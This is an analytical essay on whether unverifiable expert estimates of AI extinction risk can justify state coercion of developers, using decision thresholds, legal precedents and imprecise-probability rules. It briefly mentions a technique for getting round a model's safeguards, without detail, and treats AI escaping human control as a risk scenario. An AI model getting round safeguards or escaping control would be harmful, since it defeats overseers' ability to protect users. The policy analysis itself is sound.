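# When Expert Probability Estimates Justify State Coercion of Technology Developers

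## Probabilities that cannot be checked, and the state powers they are used to justify

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic, an American AI company, from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company switched both off for every customer (Kahn, 2026). In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic disputed the judgment of risk behind the order, saying it had reviewed a technique for getting round Fable 5's safeguards and concluded that the technique exposed no capabilities beyond those of other public models.

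Governments often use force to prevent harm, for example by quarantining travellers who may carry a disease or withholding licences from factories that might poison a river. Each such measure relies on an estimate of how likely the harm is, which people can often check against past cases. For some technologies there are no past cases, and the estimate is an expert's opinion that nobody can test before the state has to decide. Advanced AI is the main current example. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gathers published estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, which range from below 0.01%, for the computer scientist Yann LeCun, to 10–25%, for the heads of several leading AI companies. The question is when, if ever, such an estimate can justify force against the people who develop a technology.

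### Credence, and what makes it unverifiable

A credence, or subjective probability, is a person's degree of belief in a claim, stated as a probability. On the classic betting interpretation, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability*, your credence in an event is p if p units is the price at which you would either buy or sell a bet that pays one unit if the event happens and nothing if it does not. Someone with a 10% credence in a flood would buy or sell a ticket that pays $100 if there is a flood for $10.

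If a person's credences break the rules of probability, a bookmaker can sell her a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. This gives people a reason to keep their credences consistent, but it doesn't help them make those credences accurate. One person can put the probability of extinction from AI at 20% and another at one in a million, and both can be consistent.

A single outcome rarely refutes a credence. A forecaster who gives rain a 30% chance has made no mistake if it rains. Others can check her calibration, which is how closely her stated probabilities match how often the events occur. If she is well calibrated, it should rain on about 30% of the days for which she said 30%. A credence is unverifiable when nobody can run such a check in time, because the event is unique, very rare or far off, or because it would leave nobody alive to run the check.

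When a catastrophe is rare, even a decade without one can do little to show which expert's estimate is better. Suppose one expert puts the yearly chance at 1 in 100, another puts it at 1 in 10,000, and ten years pass without the catastrophe. If the chance is the same each year, the probability of such a decade is 0.99 to the tenth power, or about 90%, under the first estimate and 99.9% under the second. The decade is therefore only about 1.1 times as likely under the lower estimate, although the two estimates differ by a factor of 100.

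Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, observe that the questions that matter most to policy may take decades to resolve, by which time the chance to act may have gone. A prediction that the world will end has the further problem that nobody would be left to confirm it. The astronomer Carl Sagan, quoted in Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, said that experiment cannot verify apocalyptic predictions, "at least not more than once". The Stanford encyclopedia gives the example of a man in Britain who, during the solar eclipse of August 1999, placed a bet that would have paid him a million pounds if the world ended. The historical record is of limited help because survivors cannot find in their own past an event that would have left no survivors, so its absence is only weak evidence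 of how likely it was.

Some disputed risks can be checked. The dispute over Fable 5 was partly about something a test could settle, since anyone with access could try the same task on rival models. No such test exists today for the claim that some future system will escape human control by 2100.

### Three ways to support a probability

If nobody can check a probability against outcomes, its credibility depends on how the forecaster arrived at it. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, lists three ways a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic. The first is induction from past frequencies, as when an insurer looks up how often similar drivers have crashed. Choosing which cases count as similar, known as the reference class, always takes some judgment, though for car insurance a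 different choice might change the estimate by only a fifth or so. The second is deduction from a model that both sides trust, as when a player works out the odds of a fair die from its shape. The third is judgment alone, where the forecaster weighs what she knows and names a figure.

The economist Frank Knight drew much the same distinctions in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). He separated a priori probability (as with a die), statistical probability (as with an insurer's table) and "estimates", which are made when there is no valid basis for grouping a case with others. His example of an estimate is a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory. Knight thought the differences were matters of degree, because every case resembles others to some extent. Narayanan and Kapoor agree, and place extinction from AI at the far end of the scale, among the events least like any others.

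Asteroid impact is the one extinction risk they think the first two methods can handle. Impacts become rarer with size in a regular way. *The threat from cosmic flotsam* (Boslough, 2024) describes a distribution that spans 13 orders of magnitude in energy. Objects a few metres across explode in the atmosphere several times a year. One of about 20 metres, like the one that injured more than a thousand people around Chelyabinsk in Russia in 2013, comes every 50 years on average. An impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs has about a one in a hundred million chance of happening in any year.

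A regular curve would not be enough by itself. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal takes a similar curve fitted to more than 13,000 terrorist attacks and extends it to the whole human population. The result is a 3-in-a-billion chance of extinction by terrorism within 50 years, which titotal advises against taking seriously. The data cover three orders of magnitude and the extension covers seven more, so a slight bend in the line would cut the answer a thousandfold. Astronomers have an advantage because they can also look for the large objects themselves. Only about a thousand near-Earth objects are wider than a kilometre, and they are the easiest to find.

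Astronomers can also revise the odds for one particular object while there is still time to act. In late January 2025, the estimated chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth on 22 December 2032 passed 1%. NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) reports that the estimate reached 3.1% on 18 February, the highest the agency had ever recorded for an object of that size or larger. It fell to 1.5% a day later, then to 0.28%, and to 0.004% before the end of the month. Each night of observation shrank the region where the asteroid could be on that date. The probability could rise while Earth lay inside the region, because Earth took up a larger share of it, but collapsed once Earth fell near the edge. A remaining 4.3% chance of hitting the Moon went to zero in the same way after two more observations in February 2026 (NASA, 2026).

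None of this applies to extinction from AI. People have offered the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of them bears on whether anyone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it. Deductive attempts estimate how much computation a human brain performs and when computers will match it, but not whether people will lose control of the result. The probabilities therefore rest on judgment, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) confirms that there is no standard method for producing them.

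Judgment of this kind can be very unstable. In a survey of American college graduates that titotal cites, the median answer for extinction from AI by 2100 was 2% when the researchers asked for a percentage. When they gave people from the same sample examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked for a "1-in-X" chance, the median was 1 in 30 million. These were lay people, and experts may do better. But formal models can also produce such gaps. Beard and colleagues cite two estimates of the risk that laboratory work on enhanced influenza would cause a pandemic. Both estimates came from the same simple model, yet they differed by more than seven orders of magnitude.

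Some writers think the problem is more fundamental than poor data. *Dark Speculation* (2025) points out that a probability measure requires a list of distinct, describable events, and that with frontier AI, nobody has thought of some of the relevant events. This objection is weaker against a direct estimate of extinction risk, since "humanity is extinct by 2100" is a clear enough event, but it does count against any attempt to calculate the total risk by adding up the probabilities of separate scenarios.

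Narayanan and Kapoor think that policy can use some forecasts about AI, namely those of milestones such as benchmark scores or economic effects, because forecasters can build up a record on them. The arrival of human-level AI is also a milestone, though a vaguely defined one. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) finds that estimates of when AI will match human abilities have moved earlier across methods, although the wording of a question alone can still shift the answer by 10 to 15 years. Views on whether such a system would escape control have changed little. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that specialists and generalist forecasters argued about existential risks for four months without either side materially changing the other's view.

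Katja Grace, who has run large surveys of AI researchers, objects on her blog worldspiritsockpuppet that society acts on judgment all the time. Investors cannot calculate a company's chance of bankruptcy from how often it has gone bankrupt before, yet they guess at that chance and their guesses affect its share price. She is right that a one-off event can have a usable probability. But investors' guesses are easier to check, because thousands of companies trade at once and an investor who misjudges them loses money within a few years. Investors also risk their own money, whereas a state that acts on a probability estimate places the burden on somebody else.

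### The range of coercive measures

A coercive measure is a state order backed by penalties. Under the framework that President Trump set up in June 2026, AI developers may offer new models to the government for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. The framework is voluntary, so it is not coercive in this sense. Official requests, however, can come close to coercion. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, in the same month that Anthropic received its order.

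| Measure | Who bears most of the cost | How far the state can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory disclosure | The developer, in staff time and lost secrets | It can drop the duty, but secrets once published stay public |
| Compulsory testing | The developer, and users who wait for the product | Almost fully, apart from the delay |
| Licensing | Developers, above all small firms and newcomers | By repeal, though firms that gave up may not return |
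| Temporary halt | The developer and all its customers | Fully on paper; lost time and lost customers may not come back |
| Permanent ban | Everyone who would have used the technology | By repeal, after which skills and investment take years to rebuild |
| Criminal penalties | Individual engineers and managers | It can refund a fine but cannot give back years in prison |

The ranking is rough because criminal penalties can be used to enforce any of the other measures, and a disclosure duty that carries a prison term may frighten a developer more than a short halt. Temporary measures can also have lasting effects. Commerce withdrew the June controls within three weeks, but Anthropic had first agreed to report malicious activity and cooperate on protocols for future models, and the department kept the power to reimpose the controls.

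Restrictions also harm people who had no part in the dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of limits on open AI models, which anyone may download and run. Such limits would hurt the many users and small companies that build on these models. But the effects of delay are also irreversible once a developer has published such a model, because no later order can recall the copies.

### Probability, support and authority

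People often argue that the government must stop the work because experts put the risk at 10%. This conflates three questions: how probable the harm is, how well supported that estimate is, and who may act on it.

Knight's urn example shows the difference between the first two. If a man who knows only that the urn holds red and black balls has to bet, he must treat the colours as equally likely. A man who has counted fifty of each assigns the same probability. Both should stake the same amount on a single bet made now, but only the first man would gain by waiting and counting the balls. Knight concluded that what people do depends as much on their confidence in an estimate as on the estimate itself.

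The authority to act is a separate question from the probability, and an institution can settle it beforehand, as in planetary defence. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) issues a notification when the chance of an impact passes 1%. IAWN's *2024 YR4* (2026) records that the asteroid crossed this threshold in January 2025. Astronomers supplied the probability and an existing rule determined the response, but that response was only a warning, which coerces nobody. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* draws a comparison with defence planners, who prepare for plausible contingencies without waiting for agreement on the odds. This comparison has the same limit, because a contingency plan costs public money but does not force any business to close.

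Opponents of restrictions can also confuse whether the estimates are reliable with whether the state may coerce people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that because the estimates are weak, governments should reject restrictions on AI development. That inference also needs their stated premise that those who want to limit freedom carry the burden of evidence, because a liberal state should not coerce people on the basis of beliefs they can reasonably reject. This premise is about the state's authority, and better forecasting would neither prove nor refute it. They also write that restrictions would probably increase existential risk. A reader commented on the essay that this prediction is open to the same doubts as the ones they criticise.

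### Two kinds of error, and the evidence that prevention removes

A state that acts on a probability estimate can err by coercing when the harm would not have occurred (a false positive) or by failing to coerce when it would have (a false negative). False positives are much harder to recognise than false negatives, which are evident once the harm occurs, provided that someone survives to see it. A quiet decade after a restriction is consistent both with the restriction having averted a disaster and with there never having been any danger.

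The more effective a restriction is, the less a period without harm reveals about the original risk. If p is the probability of harm without the restriction, and e is the share of that probability the restriction removes, the chance of seeing no harm is 1 − p(1 − e). With no restriction, e is zero, and that chance is 90% if p is 10% and 99.9% if p is 0.1%. Seeing no harm is therefore only 1.11 times as likely under the lower estimate. If a restriction removes nine-tenths of the risk, the chances rise to 99% and 99.99%, and the ratio falls to 1.01. If it removes all of the risk, both chances are 100% and the outcome gives no information about p.

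This difficulty does not arise with asteroids, because observing one does not alter its path. If a spacecraft pushed one aside, astronomers could still calculate where it would have gone. With AI, there is no agreement on what would happen without intervention. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that companies work on making their systems controllable as an ordinary part of product development, so even "no safety measures" is hard to define. Beard and colleagues add that taking a risk seriously can lead people to reduce it. They generally interpret estimates as conditional on people continuing to reduce risks about as much as they do now.

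A halt or ban reduces the available evidence because it stops developers from building the systems whose behaviour would have informed the dispute. Disclosure and compulsory testing, by contrast, produce records that can later count for or against a stricter measure. Near misses can also provide evidence, and Beard and colleagues cite the risk analyst Gordon Woo's proposal to study how past incidents could have turned out worse. If a harm is local, officials can compare places that imposed a restriction with places that did not, but they could not do this for a catastrophe that reached every country.

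## How probable a harm must be before preventing it by force is worth the cost

Suppose a government accepts an expert's estimate that a technology has probability p of causing some harm. Whether a coercive measure is worthwhile then depends on three more quantities: its cost (C), including the benefits people lose while it is in force; the size of the harm (H), in the same units; and the fraction of the risk it removes (r).

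Without the measure, the expected loss is pH. With it, the state pays C for certain and the probability of harm falls to p(1 − r), so the expected loss is C + p(1 − r)H. The second figure is smaller when prH is greater than C. The threshold probability is therefore

p∗ = C / (rH)

and the measure is worth its cost only if p is above p∗.

Legal theorists reach the same threshold from the costs of the two kinds of error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* gives the derivation for criminal trials. A court should convict when the expected cost of acquitting a guilty person is greater than the expected cost of convicting an innocent one. In general, the state should act when p times the cost of a false negative exceeds (1 − p) times the cost of a false positive, which gives

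p∗ = 1 / (1 + cost of a false negative / cost of a false positive)

The threshold is 90% if convicting an innocent person is nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, and 50% if the two errors are equally bad. For a coercive measure, the loss from a false positive is C, and the loss from a false negative is rH − C, the loss the measure would have averted minus the loss it would have caused. Substituting these into the second formula gives the first. *The threshold model revisited* describes the same calculation in medicine, where a doctor should treat a patient once disease is probable enough that treating has a higher expected value than not treating.

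The threshold p∗ depends on the stakes. Kaivanto and Kwon (2015), in *The Precautionary Principle as a Heuristic Patch*, object to using the 5% significance level of scientific papers in policy because it stays the same no matter how much harm an error would do. But p∗ also depends on who judges the stakes. Jellema (2025), in *Standards of Proof for Future Crimes and Decision Theory*, reports a survey about restraining patients in psychiatric hospitals. The median former patient thought one needless restraint was as bad as 141 failures to restrain someone who needed it. The median doctor thought one such failure was as bad as seven needless restraints. Those answers give thresholds of about 99% for the former patient and 12.5% for the doctor. AI developers and people who fear their products would probably disagree in the same way.

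### An illustrative halt

Suppose, for illustration, that halting the development of advanced AI would cost $500 billion, and that the harm is the death of all 8 billion people, valued at $1 million each. The total harm, H, is then $8 quadrillion. If the halt removes 1% of the risk, rH is $80 trillion, and the break-even probability, p∗, is $500 billion divided by $80 trillion, or 0.625%.

Forecasters disagree about whether the risk exceeds that threshold. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* cites a 2022 tournament in which the median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters (generalists trained in forecasting) and 3% among AI experts. The halt is worth its cost at the AI experts' median but not at the superforecasters'.

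Modest changes to the other numbers can settle the matter either way:

| Value of a life | p∗ if r = 0.1% | p∗ if r = 1% | p∗ if r = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 6.25% | 0.625% | 0.0625% |
| $5 million | 1.25% | 0.125% | 0.0125% |

The $5 million figure comes from *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a law article about whether a court should stop a particle collider that some people feared would destroy the Earth. Both medians justify the halt at that value and an r of 1%, but neither does at $1 million and an r of 0.1%. The thresholds also rise in proportion to the cost of the halt. If it also delayed medicines and economic growth worth ten times the original $500 billion, every threshold in the table would be roughly ten times higher.

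The formula also gives the minimum effectiveness a halt needs to be worth its cost. If each life is valued at $1 million, the halt must remove at least 0.2% of the risk under the AI experts' 3% estimate, or at least 1.6% under the 0.38% estimate. If it removes less than about one part in 16,000 of the risk, p∗ is above 100%, and the halt is not worth its cost even if extinction is certain without it.

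### Whether a halt removes any of the risk

Public argument is mostly about p, the probability of the harm, but r, the proportion by which intervention would reduce p, is at least as hard to estimate. In the baseline model of *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the probability of a global catastrophe is 80% if countries race and 6.7% if they all keep to a 24-month pause, so r is about 92%. If the takeoff in AI capabilities lasts 36 months instead of 18, the probabilities are 87% and 26%, and r is 70%. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the best-timed pause lowers a 75% probability by 48 percentage points, so r is 64%. Timing matters in that model because a pause lowers the total hazard only at some stages of development. All these values of r depend on assumed hazard rates, which are as hard to check as p.

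They also depend on other countries. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that each choose whether to race or pause. In one of its four scenarios, the leading state pauses because it fears catastrophe, and the lagging state races because it sees a chance to overtake. A government that halts only its own companies could therefore incur the full C for a small r, or let a less careful developer take the lead.

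If a measure raises the risk, r is negative and no probability justifies the measure, even though every probability exceeds the negative value of C/(rH). The harm the measure does grows as p rises. Narayanan and Kapoor expect restrictions on AI to raise the risk. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) mentions one argument for that view, that faster technological development can bring safety sooner. Someone who accepts this argument has more reason to oppose a halt if they are very worried about AI than if they are not worried at all.

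For the same reason, estimates of what society should pay to avoid extinction do not by themselves support any particular measure. *The Economics of p(doom)* finds that even if the risk is as low as LeCun estimates, a benevolent planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid it. But the calculation compares a risky future with one where a good outcome is certain, so it assumes an r of 100%.

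### Learned Hand's formula

In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), the American judge Learned Hand held that a barge owner who fails to take adequate precautions is negligent if their burden (B) is less than the probability that the barge will break away (P) times the injury that would result (L). The case concerned the Anna C, one of six barges that broke loose from a New York pier on 4 January 1944 after two men from a tug had adjusted their lines. The Anna C hit a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in the barge, and it sank with its cargo. Hand had to decide whether the owner was partly to blame, because the bargee who should have been looking after the barge had been ashore for 21 hours.

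This is the threshold formula with r set to 1. Hand dealt with r separately, by considering what a bargee could have changed. The men from the tug would have ignored any protest about the lines, so the bargee's absence did not cause the collision, and Hand let the owner recover all of the collision damages. But a bargee would have found the leak and called for help, and the tugs had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat, so the owner had to bear a share of the losses from the sinking.

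Hand put no figures on his three variables. He based his ruling on the short January days and the busy wartime harbour, and held only that the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours. He also took into account the burden on the bargee, writing that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison".

A court applies this rule after an accident, when it can examine what happened and make somebody pay. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, points out that a court could hold few if any parties to account after an existential catastrophe, and proposes charging developers beforehand, through a fee on each training run that rises with the risk estimated in surveys of experts. The surveys would reward answers that are more common than the respondents predicted, which gives experts a reason to be honest. With such a fee, the state would not need a threshold that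 separates permitted from forbidden work. But an honest guess can still be wrong, and with stakes this high a fee may amount to a ban. If the fee equalled the expected loss, at $1 million a life, a training run with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone would cost the developer $8 billion.

### From Dennis to Brandenburg

Hand later applied the same reasoning to political speech. In 1949 a jury convicted eleven leaders of the US Communist Party of conspiring to advocate the violent overthrow of the government, though prosecutors did not accuse them of attempting it. Under earlier decisions, the state could punish such speech only if it created a "clear and present danger". On appeal, as the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Dennis v. United States* recounts, Hand considered how long a government must wait to act after discovering a conspiracy. He concluded that courts must decide whether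 the "gravity of the 'evil,' discounted by its improbability" justifies the restriction on speech needed to avoid the danger.

The U.S. Supreme Court adopted this rule in *Dennis v. United States* (1951) and upheld the convictions of the defendants, all but one of whom had been sentenced to five years in prison. Chief Justice Fred Vinson's opinion contains no estimate of how likely a revolution was. He refused to make the probability of success the criterion because he held that even an attempt with no chance of success would do serious damage. As evidence of danger, he cited the party's discipline, uprisings in other countries and the tense state of the world. Because the harm at stake was the overthrow of the government, discounting it for improbability made little difference.

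Justice Robert Jackson agreed with the result but thought that no court could apply the test to a nationwide conspiracy. Judges would have to predict how well Communist propaganda would work and how fast the government might decay, and their answers would "reflect our own political predilections and nothing more". Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar complaint about AI forecasts, but Jackson drew the opposite conclusion, one that favored the state. He argued that because nobody could estimate the danger, the government should not have to prove it and could punish the conspiracy itself.

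In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader who had told a filmed rally that "revengeance" might be necessary. The Court held that a state may forbid advocacy of violence only when the speaker aims to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. The severity of that action is not part of the test. The Court did not overrule *Dennis*, and wrote that that decision had rested on the same principle. Justice William Douglas disagreed, writing that *Dennis* had distorted the older test "beyond recognition". He wrote that the threats in such cases had been "always puny" and that nervous judges had made them seem serious.

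*Probability Thresholds* (Masur 2007) describes the Court's approach as a floor on probability, below which a danger does not count, however large it is. Masur defends the floor because the government has more information about a threat than anyone who could contradict it, and because judges overstate dangers that are very unlikely but frightening. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2002) cites evidence that differences in probability matter relatively little to people once they feel strong emotions. Masur's argument about information is weaker for AI, because a developer usually knows more about its model than officials do. His argument about frightening dangers applies to extinction at least as much as to revolution.

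The problem with the test in *Dennis* is that officials supply the numbers. The retreat from it does not show that multiplying gravity by probability is wrong. If the harm is large enough, the product will outweigh the burden of the measure even when officials have overstated the probability a thousandfold, so they have little reason to examine their estimate carefully. Requiring imminence makes them point to evidence that others can check, such as a crowd and what the speaker told it to do. Jackson himself noted that by the time a street-corner speech comes to trial, the danger either has matured or was never there.

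But *Brandenburg* is about speech, which the US constitution specially protects and which opponents can answer with speech of their own. People can't counter a dangerous AI system by arguing against it. An imminence rule would also make a government wait until it was too late to stop a slowly growing danger, which was Jackson's objection to the older test. The case for making officials support their probability with evidence applies to technology better than the case for making them wait until harm is imminent.

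### Tiny probabilities of enormous harms

As H grows, p∗ falls towards zero. Suppose the harm includes the loss of 10 quadrillion future people, also valued at $1 million each. The same halt, with an r of 1%, is then worth its cost if the probability of extinction is above 1 in 200 million. In a thought experiment known as Pascal's mugging, a stranger with no evidence promises you an astronomical reward for your wallet, and by a simple expected-value calculation you should hand it over because the promise might just be true. Philosophers call it fanaticism to let minute probabilities of vast stakes decide everything. A state that did so could coerce almost anyone, since few activities can be proven to have a risk below 1 in 200 million. Courts can face such cases, as the collider shows. With 8 billion lives at $5 million each, a court should stop a $10 billion collider if the chance that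 it destroys the Earth is above 1 in 4 million.

Defenders of restrictions on AI can reply that they do not need tiny probabilities. The threshold for the illustrative halt is 0.6%, counting only people now alive. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a 1% risk to billions of lives would have drastic implications for policy, but deny that anyone has the evidence for such a figure. The philosopher David Thorstad makes a similar complaint about arguments for protecting the far future. In Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)*, he describes a "nontrivial probability gambit", in which a writer gives a disputed claim a probability of, say, 1% and then relies on the high stakes to justify acting on it. One of his targets, Richard Yetter Chappell, holds that a 1% chance of extremely high stakes is enough to affect what we should do. Chappell is right about the arithmetic, but a 1% credence needs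 support as much as a 50% credence does, and more so when the state will use it to justify coercing somebody.

Regulators take a cruder approach and ignore probabilities below a cut-off. Adler (2007), in *Why De Minimis?*, finds such rules throughout US risk regulation. Any cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, and people can evade it by dividing a risk into parts. A thousand projects, each with a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, might all pass, although their combined chance is almost 0.1%. The judge Richard Posner instead adjusted the value of a life according to the probability of losing it. *The Black Hole Case* rejects this, arguing that a life is worth the same whatever the odds.

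A better reply is that vast stakes also magnify any chance that the measure backfires. If a halt has a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing extinction, it may have a similar chance of causing it, for instance by driving the work into secret laboratories. The case for a halt depends on the difference between these chances, and nobody can tell whether a difference that small is positive or negative. This reply needs no probability cut-off, but it is much weaker against a risk of 1% or more if someone can explain how the measure would reduce it.

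### When to wait for more information

Even if p is above p∗, the state may do better to wait. Take the illustrative halt again, with lives at $1 million, an r of 1% and a credence of 1%. Halting now has an expected benefit of $800 billion and costs $500 billion, a net gain of $300 billion. Suppose a year of testing would show for certain whether the danger is real. A state that waited would pay for the halt only if the danger was real, which has a 1% chance, so its expected net gain would be $795 billion. That is $495 billion more than from halting now, provided that the halt would work as well a year later.

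If the delay destroys a fraction d of the halt's effect, waiting is still better when

(1 − p)C > p · d · rH

The left side is the expected saving from avoiding a needless halt, and the right side is the expected loss of protection. At a credence of 1%, waiting is better as long as it reduces the halt's effect by less than 62%. At 3%, the AI experts' estimate, the limit is 20%.

Real tests are less conclusive, and a state gains less by waiting when the tests are less informative. A year without an incident provides almost no evidence about the risk by itself, so a state that delays a halt has a reason to require testing and disclosure in the meantime.

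Irreversibility removes the case for waiting when d is close to 1, which happens if the harm would arrive before the test results or if the developer would by then have published a model that nobody can recall. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) goes further, recommending that AI be developed slowly enough to keep existential risk negligible, for example below 0.001% per century, because "extinction is forever". But 0.001% of $8 quadrillion is $80 billion, less than the cost of the illustrative halt. A standard this strict makes sense only if future generations count for a great deal, which brings back the problem of fanaticism.

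Restrictions can also cause irreversible losses, such as the deaths of patients whom a delayed medicine would have saved. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* warns against eliminating the worst case when doing so imposes high risks and costs, gives up large benefits or creates new risks of unknown size. A state also cannot always sustain a halt while it gathers evidence. In the baseline model of *Agreements Have a Clock*, a lagging country would need 12 months to catch up at the start of a pause, but less than six after two years of full compliance. Breaking the agreement becomes more tempting as that time shrinks, and the last review date the agreement can support is in about month 19.

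## What to do when expert estimates differ by orders of magnitude

The threshold formula needs a single probability, but a government that consults several experts on AI may get several. Suppose their estimates of the chance of extinction range from 0.01% to 12%. The illustrative halt costs $500 billion, removes 1% of the risk and is worth its cost if the probability is above about 0.6%. It averts an expected loss of $8 billion if the probability is 0.01%, and $9.6 trillion, about 19 times its cost, if the probability is 12%.

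One response is to treat the whole range of estimates as the government's belief. This is an imprecise probability, a set of probabilities used when the evidence does not support a single number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee whose members each hold one precise probability. The committee believes only what all its members believe. Here, the members all agree that the chance of extinction is at least 1 in 10,000, but they disagree about whether the halt is justified, so the government has no verdict on it.

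Having no verdict is different from judging the two options equally good. If they were equally good, even a small saving would make the halt the better option, but cutting a billion dollars from its cost still leaves no verdict. The cost would have to fall below $8 billion before every member supported the halt, or rise above $9.6 trillion before every member opposed it.

### Can a range be reduced to one number?

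Friedman and Zeckhauser (2013), in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, argue that a range of estimates always implies a single number when someone has to choose an action. Their example is the 2011 debate over whether Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. President Obama heard estimates from 30% to 95% and complained that they gave him "not more certainty but more confusion". If two of the estimates, 40% and 80%, are equally plausible, the overall chance is their average, 60%. Acting on a lower figure gives the 40% estimate extra weight.

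This is correct once someone has chosen the weights. In the Abbottabad example the choice matters little, because no weighting can change the answer by more than a factor of two. When the estimates are 0.01% and 12%, the weighting can change the answer by a factor of 1,200. Equal weights give 6%, which is ten times the threshold for the halt.

The method of averaging matters too. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) describes logarithmic pooling, which suits experts who have read the same evidence but interpreted it differently. With equal weights, it combines 0.01% and 12% into 0.37%, and at that probability the halt is no longer worth its cost.

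An average can also hide what the experts know. The Stanford encyclopedia's *Historical appendix* describes three tennis matches imagined by the philosophers Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin. In the first, you know the players are equally good. In the second, you have never heard of either player, and in the third, you know one is much better but not which. You might give each player a 50% chance in all three matches, but in the third you know 50% is wrong. Averaging expert estimates of 0.01% and 12% to get 6% may likewise produce a number that neither expert believes.

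Using ranges has its own difficulties. The philosopher Adam Elga imagines someone offered two bets, one after the other, on a coin of unknown bias. One bet loses $10 on heads and wins $15 on tails, and the other does the reverse. A person whose probability for heads ranges from 0 to 100% may refuse each bet, although taking both would guarantee a gain of $5. Some philosophers reply with decision rules that forbid refusing both, and others say refusing both is permissible. A regulator could make the same mistake by rejecting, one at a time, two measures that together would do good whichever adviser was right.

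### Three rules for acting on a range

To reach a decision, the government also needs a rule for handling the range of estimates. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2007) compares six such rules. When the choice is whether to impose a measure, three simple rules illustrate the problem: act on the highest probability, the lowest, or a weighted average of the two.

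A disclosure duty that costs $50 million and removes 0.01% of the risk, a hundredth of what the halt removes, has a threshold of 0.00625%.

| Rule | Probability used | Halt | Disclosure duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on the highest value | 12% | Impose | Impose |
| Act on the lowest value | 0.01% | Reject | Impose |
| Weight the two equally | 6% | Impose | Impose |
| Give the highest value a weight of 5% | 0.61% | Reject | Impose |

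The disclosure duty is worth its cost even at the lowest estimate of the risk, where it averts $80 million in expected losses. It can therefore be adopted while the advisers still disagree about the probability of extinction, as long as they agree that disclosure would reduce the risk at all. Whether a halt is justified depends entirely on the rule for handling their conflicting estimates.

The Hurwicz rule weights the two ends of the range of estimates by how cautious the decision-maker wants to be, whereas the weights in Friedman and Zeckhauser's example express how plausible each estimate is. An expert may be able to help judge plausibility but has no special authority over how much caution a society should want.

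Acting on the lowest estimate and acting on the highest place the burden of proof on opposite sides. A state that uses the lowest coerces developers only if every estimate supports coercion, while a state that uses the highest coerces them if any estimate supports it. Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden on those who would limit freedom, so they are in effect choosing the lowest estimate.

Both extreme rules also give great power to the adviser with the most extreme view. A single adviser could block even the disclosure duty by putting the risk at one in a million, or justify almost any measure by putting it at 90%. A government that uses either rule needs some test of which estimates belong in the range.

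### How well supported the number is

The economist John Maynard Keynes distinguished the probability of a conclusion from the weight of the evidence for it. New evidence can make a conclusion more or less probable, but Keynes held that it "will always increase its 'weight'". In Knight's urn example, the man who has counted the balls has more evidence behind his estimate of 50% than the man who has not. Keynes opened his chapter *The Weight of Arguments*, first published in 1921, by admitting that he did not know how much importance to attach to the idea.

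In *Confidence and decision*, Brian Hill (2013), a decision theorist at HEC Paris, argues that the more is at stake in a decision, the more confidence the decision maker needs in a probability estimate to rely on it. He describes a governor who must decide whether to allow a factory whose fumes could damage nearby maize. The experts disagree somewhat, but the governor takes a probability of at most 1 in 100,000 as representative and approves the factory. After the project falls through, he receives a proposal to grow genetically modified maize on the same land. The chance that its pollen will reach other farms is the same, but the benefits and the possible damage are both a thousand times larger. By expected value he should approve this too, since both sides of the comparison have grown by the same factor. The governor hesitates, and Hill thinks this is reasonable because the governor is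 not confident enough in the estimate to rely on it when the possible damage is so much larger.

Hill's maxim is that the higher the stakes, the more confidence a belief needs before it may play a role in the decision. He represents beliefs as nested probability ranges, and a decision-maker who needs more confidence must use a wider range. In his example, a governor considers a bet that wins $10,000 or loses $1 million. His advisers put the chance of losing at no more than 1 in 100,000, but the governor is sure only that it is no more than 1 in 100. The bet's expected value is about $9,990 if the chance of losing is 1 in 100,000, and minus $100 if it is 1 in 100. Under Hill's rule, the governor can accept this bet based on his advisers' estimate and still refuse one a thousand times larger.

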